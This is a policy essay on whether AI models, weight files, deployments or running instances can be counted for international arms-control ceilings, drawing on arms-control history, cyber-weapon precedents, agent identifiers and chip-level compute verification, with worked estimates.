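States might be able to count agents through the websites, banks and people the agents deal with. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session with Claude 3. The paper compares this to an identifier for a particular Boeing 747, which also leads to information about other aircraft of that type. It suggests that identifiers are most useful where an AI system could do a lot of good or harm, for example by moving money or contacting people.

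*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that an agent's identifier could come with its system card or safety certificates and could link sub-agents to the agent that created them. If an agent split a harmful task into ten innocent-looking parts, investigators could use these links to reconnect the parts. Officials could also use them to count the whole group as one agent or to count every member, but both states would have to make the same choice.

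An identifier needs a system that keeps it unique. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which tell agents apart within one organization's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. If one agent booked a trip through an airline, a hotel and a bank, and each gave it a local identifier, adding up the three companies' records would give three agents. If each company also linked its local identifier to a global one, officials could see that all three records referred to the same agent.

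Identifiers prove less than the key log does. A bank that receives a valid identifier knows only that somebody registered an agent and that whoever is contacting the bank has that agent's credentials. Someone could have stolen these, a risk *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges. An operator could also run 50 agents behind one identifier, or register 50 identifiers for one agent, and either would be very easy unless the identifier were tied to something scarce.

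Registration would work best for commercial agents, which worry rival states least. Their operators have a reason to register because a bank or an airline can refuse to deal with an agent that has no identifier. An agent that analyzes intercepted messages on a closed military network never has to deal with an outside company, so its operator lacks that reason. An agent running from an unencrypted copy of the weights also would not need an identifier to write malware or plan an attack.

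### Sixty, 180 or 90,000

The hypothetical developer's government could choose from at least the following figures. The number of agents depends on how many of the conversations are steps in an agent's work. The daily figure assumes 8 hours at peak and 16 hours at the night-time level.

| What the official counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Replicas at night | 60 |
| Replicas at peak | 180 |
| Conversations at night | 30,000 |
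| Conversations at peak | 90,000 |
| Agents at peak | 0 to 90,000 |
| Replica-hours in a day | 2,400 |
| Instances of the small distilled model on strangers' computers | Unknown |

Replica-hours, the total time that all replicas run, are the steadiest of these measures because they do not depend on when the official counts. The 2,400 replica-hours a day in the table equal an average of 100 replicas running at once. But if the developer's engineers joined the replicas in pairs, each new replica would have twice the chips and handle 1,000 conversations. The daily total would then fall to 1,200 replica-hours, even though the model would still handle 90,000 conversations at peak.

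## Whether any count can support a numerical commitment

The table shows how each of the five units does on the six tests and what the invented developer's government could report.

| | Base models | Weight files | Derivatives | Deployments | Running instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear identity | Passes if states agree on continued training, merging and distillation | Passes for exact copies only | Fails | Fails | Passes only if states choose between replicas, conversations and agents |
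| Costly addition | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes for replicas only |
| Observability | Partly passes | Fails | Passes for some published ones | Passes for public services | Passes only with access to the chips |
| Relation to capability | Weak | Weak after the first copy | Weak | Weak | Strongest of the five |
| Stability over time | Good from day to day, weaker over years | Fails | Fails | Good from day to day, weak over years | Fails |
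| No cheap uncounted substitute | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Count for the example holdings | 1 or 2 | 22 distinct files, or 3 to 183 copies of the final weights | 400 to 5,401 | 2 to 403 | 60 to 90,000 |

Base models fail the fewest tests, but none of the five units rules out an easy substitute. In the bottom row of the table, the count for one company on one day ranges from 1 to 90,000 depending on the unit, so two honest governments could sign the same ceiling and mean very different things by it.

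### The case against ceilings on software

These results suggest a general argument that no ceiling on models will work:

1. A ceiling constrains a state only if exceeding it is expensive or other states would notice.
2. Copying, altering or renaming a model is cheap, and other states rarely notice.
3. Ceilings on weight files, derivatives and deployments therefore do not constrain anyone.
4. Copying does not change a count of base models, but that count shows neither who has a model nor what it can do.
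5. Other states can check a count of running instances only through the chips.

If all five claims are true, no count of software alone can cap what a state can do with AI.

The opening claim is too strong. Some governments would keep to a limit that they could break easily and secretly, because their own laws require it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, consider this a weakness of arms control. They argue that American institutions ruled out cheating by the United States during the Cold War, while Washington often had to trust a deceptive opponent not to cheat. They expect China to sign limits on AI and ignore them.

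Their account of the Cold War is harsher than the record of its numerical limits supports. Baker finds no widely accepted case in which either superpower kept far more strategic weapons than a ratified, monitored treaty allowed. This is only weak evidence that the monitoring worked, since neither side seems to have tested it with a violation that large. But it suggests that rivals can keep to a ceiling when breaking it is expensive and likely to be detected.

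A ceiling that restrains only the more law-abiding state disadvantages that state and is unlikely to last. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that states mostly obeyed the laws of war when their enemies did. Domestic institutions sometimes kept democracies complying after an opponent had broken the rules, but one-sided restraint was rare. Breaking a ceiling between rivals must therefore carry some disadvantage or risk of exposure, even if a few governments would respect the ceiling without either.

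Exposure can also come from the people involved. Large AI projects tend to have hundreds of employees. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side could run a secure office near a developer's premises, which employees would visit in turn. If every visit lasted equally long, the developer could not tell who had reported something. Suppose that everyone who knows of a violation has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it. For a secret training run with 200 participants, the chance of at least one report is

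1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87.

For two engineers who copy a weight file, it is

1 − 0.99^2 ≈ 0.02.

In practice the chances would not be independent, because a state can pick loyal staff and tell each of them only part of the plan. Even so, a secret shared by 200 people is much harder to keep than one shared by two. Baker and colleagues doubt that staff reports would reliably reveal small deployments, because these need so few people.

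Altering a model is just as easy to hide. Lamberth and Scharre point out that if a permitted weapon differs from a banned one only in its software, a state can update the software once the inspectors have left. As possible remedies, they mention devices on the weapon that continuously monitor its software and alert inspectors to any change, or building the permitted code into hardware that nobody can rewrite. Encrypting weights so that only approved chips can load them would have a similar effect. All of these work by controlling a machine, so they support the argument that software alone cannot be capped. Continuous monitoring is also risky, because a routine update just before a conflict could look like a violation.

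### The precedent of cyber weapons

Governments have faced much the same problem with malicious software. Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, ask how a state could count virtual weapons that nobody can destroy and that their owner could keep regenerating. A total would also be a poor measure of strength, because some cyber weapons work only against a particular system. Their builders' skill may be easier to assess, but an agreement can hardly cap it.

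Checking a declared total would be just as difficult. Malicious code can be written almost anywhere, so inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks, which would show them those networks' weaknesses. States could instead spy on each other's networks, much as they once relied on satellites, but they would have to break in rather than watch from a distance. A government that discovers an intruder may be unable to tell whether the intruder is checking compliance or preparing an attack.

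Vincent Boulanin reaches similar conclusions in an essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Cyber weapons cost almost nothing to reproduce and store, which makes stockpiles hard to monitor, and new ones appear so quickly that an official list would always be out of date. All three writers still see room for cooperation. Borghard and Lonergan recommend confidence-building measures, and Boulanin suggests norms such as a promise not to attack civilian infrastructure.

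The precedent applies well to weight files and derivatives, which, like malicious code, are easy to copy and hard to find. It applies less well to training and running large models, because that requires specialized chips that other states have some chance of tracking, while a small team can write malicious code on ordinary computers.

Computer scientists have also shown that states could reduce secret stockpiles without counting them. In *ExTRUST*, Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023) propose a system for comparing lists of exploits, which are programs or techniques that take advantage of a software flaw. Governments keep some of these flaws secret for use against their rivals, but they also leave their own hospitals and power companies exposed by doing so. If two governments know about the same flaw, each has less reason to keep it secret, because the other may already be using it or defending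 against it.

The system works roughly as follows:

1. Each state describes every flaw on its list in a standard format, which names the type of weakness, the affected product and the faulty function, and hashes the description.
2. It adds random dummy entries until its list reaches an agreed length, so that the other states cannot see how many real entries it has.
3. It attaches two secret keys to each entry, one meaning "only you have this" and the other "someone else has it too".
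4. The states' computers jointly compare the lists by a method called multi-party computation, which gives a result without revealing any state's entries to the others.
5. The calculation releases one key for each entry. Everyone can see the keys, but only the state that chose a key knows which entry it belongs to and what it means.

A state that learns of a match can tell the software's maker about the flaw, and a fix makes the exploit largely useless to everyone. Simply exchanging hashes would be unsafe, because a rival could guess the descriptions. In a benchmark that used a stand-in calculation of the right size, the comparison took 31 minutes for five states with up to 500 entries each, and a little over eight hours for 15 states with up to 1,000 each. The system misses a match if two states describe the same flaw differently, and a state can also leave its best exploits off the list.

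Reinhold and colleagues partly answer the pessimism about controlling cyber weapons. Their system could shrink stockpiles without any state learning another's total, but it could not support a ceiling on their size.

The system would be less useful for AI models, because governments lack the same incentive to take part. A flaw that two states know about endangers both, but a stolen model is still useful to the thief after its owner learns of the theft, so the thief would leave the model off its list. A more promising use may be to compare the flaws that models find. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's disclosure that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. If rival states' models tend to find the same flaws, the states' lists will overlap more and the system will report more matches.

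### The charge of a category error

Dodge and Hochberg reject any numerical limit on AI. They call it a "category error" to apply the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control to a technology with so many uses. The same model, they write, can draft a legal brief in the morning, write a phishing campaign at noon and help design proteins that evening, "with no inspectable change in inventory". In their view, states really compete over chip time, weights, engineers and electricity, none of which suits inspections or ceilings. They disclose that an AI model, Claude, wrote most of the section that makes this argument.

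Their example is a strong objection to counting models as a way to limit what people do with them, because the count is the same whether a base model helps a lawyer or a criminal. Their objection to limits on hardware is less convincing, because they want the United States to deny China advanced chips and cloud computing through strict export controls, which also requires someone to know where the chips go. They admit that people get around current controls. In 2025 Singapore charged three men over a scheme that allegedly hid the destination of servers with restricted NVIDIA chips, and a Reuters review of public tenders found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services.

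Leaks do less damage to a limit on chips than to a limit on copies. Someone who smuggles 1,000 chips gains only those chips, but someone who steals one copy of a model's weights can make any number of further copies. Lamberth and Scharre argue that controls on chips can work even if they leak somewhat, because a violator needs so many chips. They think such controls are best applied to training, because running a finished model takes far less computing power.

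They are also more hopeful about agreements on particular military uses. They consider a ban on all military AI unworkable, but think states could restrict some applications if the rules were clear and each side could check compliance. Often the easiest approach would be to regulate something physical. If states worried about swarms of small armed drones, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software, because a drone's size is easier to observe than its code. Several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missiles for similar reasons, even though the governments mainly cared about the nuclear ones. Or states could agree to cap small armed drones at 5,000 each, which would limit their use of AI in one kind of weapon without anyone having to count models.

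Baker's optimism is about inspecting chips, too. Harack and colleagues also think verification in data centers is workable, but they expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI inside weapons and other mobile devices.

Dodge and Hochberg, Lamberth and Scharre, and Baker disagree less about counting than their conclusions suggest. They all regard chips as a better point of control than copies of models. They mainly disagree about whether rivals would let each other inspect the chips and would then keep their promises. Dodge and Hochberg's evidence for pessimism is mostly political, and better inspection technology would not address all of it.

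### How much a check of the chips can settle

If two states do allow inspections, Baker and colleagues would have inspectors check that a declaration is complete by establishing that the declared models and outputs came from the declared work, that all use of known data centers is accounted for, and that there are no hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. A dishonest state would focus its cheating on whichever of these is hardest to check, so a perfect record of the declared work would not help much if another data center remained undiscovered.

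Even at a known site, measurement errors leave room for undeclared work. One method estimates how much computing chips have done from their electricity use and compares it with the declared jobs. Take a site with 100,000 chips that runs for 90 days:

100,000 × 24 × 90 = 216 million chip-hours.

If the estimate can be off by 5 percent, the uncertainty is 10.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek-V3's training took 2.79 million, so an error that size could hide almost four such runs. Alternatively, the operator could set aside 5,000 chips for undeclared replicas. At 16 chips each, that is enough for about 312 replicas, well above the invented developer's peak of 180.

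Efficiency causes a similar difficulty. Developers commonly get about half of their chips' theoretical maximum speed during training. If an inspector assumed 40 percent and the operator achieved 50, the inspector would miss a fifth of the computing. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume a highly efficient operation and help honest operators reach that level, so that those operators can account for all their chips' time.

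Checking the chips can therefore support a limit on very large activities much better than a limit on small ones. A limit of 100 large training runs leaves some room for error, but a limit of 180 replicas would be meaningless if another 312 could go undetected.

The capability behind each unit also changes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would do as much as a run of

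3 × 3 × 3 × 10^24 = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

does today. A ceiling on the computing used in training would have to fall every year to keep limiting the same abilities. Even so, it would slow down a state that wanted to go beyond them.

### A limit of zero

A ban is a numerical commitment with a limit of zero, and it avoids some of the problems of counting. If two states ban a certain kind of model, an inspector who finds one has found a violation, however many copies exist. If they instead capped such models at 100, the inspector would also have to establish how many others there were and whether some of them were the same model under another name.

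Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. But a ban still needs a careful definition. Before the First World War, states had outlawed only poison gas released from projectiles. When Germany first used chlorine on a large scale, at Ypres, its troops released it from canisters, which the wording technically allowed.

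A limit of zero also doesn't help if nobody could detect a violation. Lamberth and Scharre doubt that a state could observe whether a rival had kept AI out of its nuclear command system. A ban on holding a publicly downloadable model would be even less realistic, since anyone could have a copy on a spare drive. Bans make the most sense for activities that are hard to hide and haven't happened yet, such as training a model much larger than any that exists.

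Scher and colleagues propose a ban of this kind, but with a threshold that is low by current standards. An agreement led by the United States and China would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. By their estimate, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They want to prevent the creation of AI much more capable than people until developers know how to make it safe, though they accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

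The agreement would also put any group of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s under monitoring. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 percent use, 16 H100s would need

10^24 ÷ (16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5) ≈ 126 million seconds,

or about four years, to reach the banned level. They would reach the lower threshold of 10^22 in about 15 days. The chip rule would therefore make the ban difficult to break at a single small site, but someone with 16 unmonitored chips could easily carry out a run that should have had approval. Better algorithms would make such runs more useful every year. This is one reason why Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research, which is much more intrusive than a limit on computing and probably harder for governments to accept.

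### Counting new training runs each year

States could also limit how many large models they train each year instead of how many they have. A yearly count resets to zero each January, so it doesn't require proof that a developer has deleted its old models. Copying a model also doesn't add to the count.

Inspectors could also work out the largest number of runs that a state's known chips would allow. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours. A state with 100,000 such chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, enough for

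876 ÷ 56 ≈ 15 runs.

If the state had promised no more than five runs, it could account for 280 million chip-hours with them. It would have to show that most of the remaining 596 million went to other work, such as answering customers. No comparable calculation gives an upper limit on the number of weight files.

A yearly limit on the number of models trained would encourage developers to train larger ones, much as limits on launchers encouraged missiles with more warheads. With the same chips, the state could train five models with about three times as much computing each instead of 15. To prevent this, the agreement would need to limit the size of each run or the total computing used for training. It would also need rules for a run that starts in December and ends in February, and for a developer that keeps training an old model.

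Scher and Thiergart warn that a state trying to evade a limit might spread one large run over clusters of, for example, 5,000 chips, so inspectors may need to watch even fairly small data centers. Inspectors would also need to check these sites often, since 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days, between two yearly visits.

The history of arms control offers some guidance on who might do this. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. In treaties between two states, the states nearly always inspected each other. Inspectors from international organizations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. For AI, the three researchers recommend that a new organization monitor computing continuously and visit sites when something looks wrong.

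New training runs are also an incomplete measure of progress. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that a developer can give a reasoning model new abilities by letting it do more computing while it answers, without another training run. A yearly limit on training runs would slow progress that comes from new training but would not restrict this method.

### Numbers that inform without binding

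Daley examines an agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing. The agreement would not limit how many declared models each country could train.

Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities, but thinks two states might accept it if both wanted to avoid surprises. A state that expected a small lead to give it lasting dominance would have less reason to agree. The timing of the declaration matters because a model is easy to copy. Daley writes that inspectors have "information, not a warning" if they discover a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

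Even this modest bargain would require the two sides to agree on how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have needed inspections. Daley expects similar disputes over AI. A state that fears espionage will restrict access to its data centers, which leaves its rival less certain and gives domestic opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more access.

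If a government reports 12 base models and the true number is 13, its rival still knows roughly how large its program is. Under a ceiling of 12, the same mistake would put it in violation. Reporting may also help officials agree on definitions before any limit depends on them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint American and Chinese paper by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), examines how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that another state could check. Another state could potentially check the claim "we began four training runs above 10^26 FLOP this year", but not "we will train AI responsibly".

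A rival state can also use its own intelligence to estimate how complete a list is. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a state declares 12 base models. Its rival already knew of 10 through its own intelligence, and 8 of those are on the list. The rival had therefore found 8 of the 12 declared models, or two thirds. If it is equally good at finding undeclared ones, the 10 it knows about are two thirds of the total:

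10 ÷ (8 ÷ 12) = 15 models.

The two lists together contain 14 different models, so about one more is probably missing from both. The rival already has two undeclared models to ask about, though it may hesitate if asking would reveal how it found them.

With such small numbers, the estimate is very sensitive to mistakes. If the rival fails to recognize one declared model because it has a new name, the overlap falls from 8 to 7 and the estimate rises to about 17. The rules for telling models apart therefore matter even when there is no limit on the count.

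The method also assumes that undeclared models are as easy to find as declared ones. This may be reasonable for fish, but a government that leaves a model off its list will usually try to hide it. Suppose the rival has only a one-in-five chance of finding a hidden model. The two undeclared models it knows about would then suggest about ten hidden ones, for a total of 12 + 10 = 22 rather than the estimated 15. The rival cannot use the overlap to correct for this, because the overlap shows only how well its intelligence works on models that the other state was willing to declare.

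The International Atomic Energy Agency made a similar mistake. Baker recounts that its original inspection system concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and failed to detect secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Part of Iraq's weapons program was in buildings next to the declared sites that inspectors were visiting.
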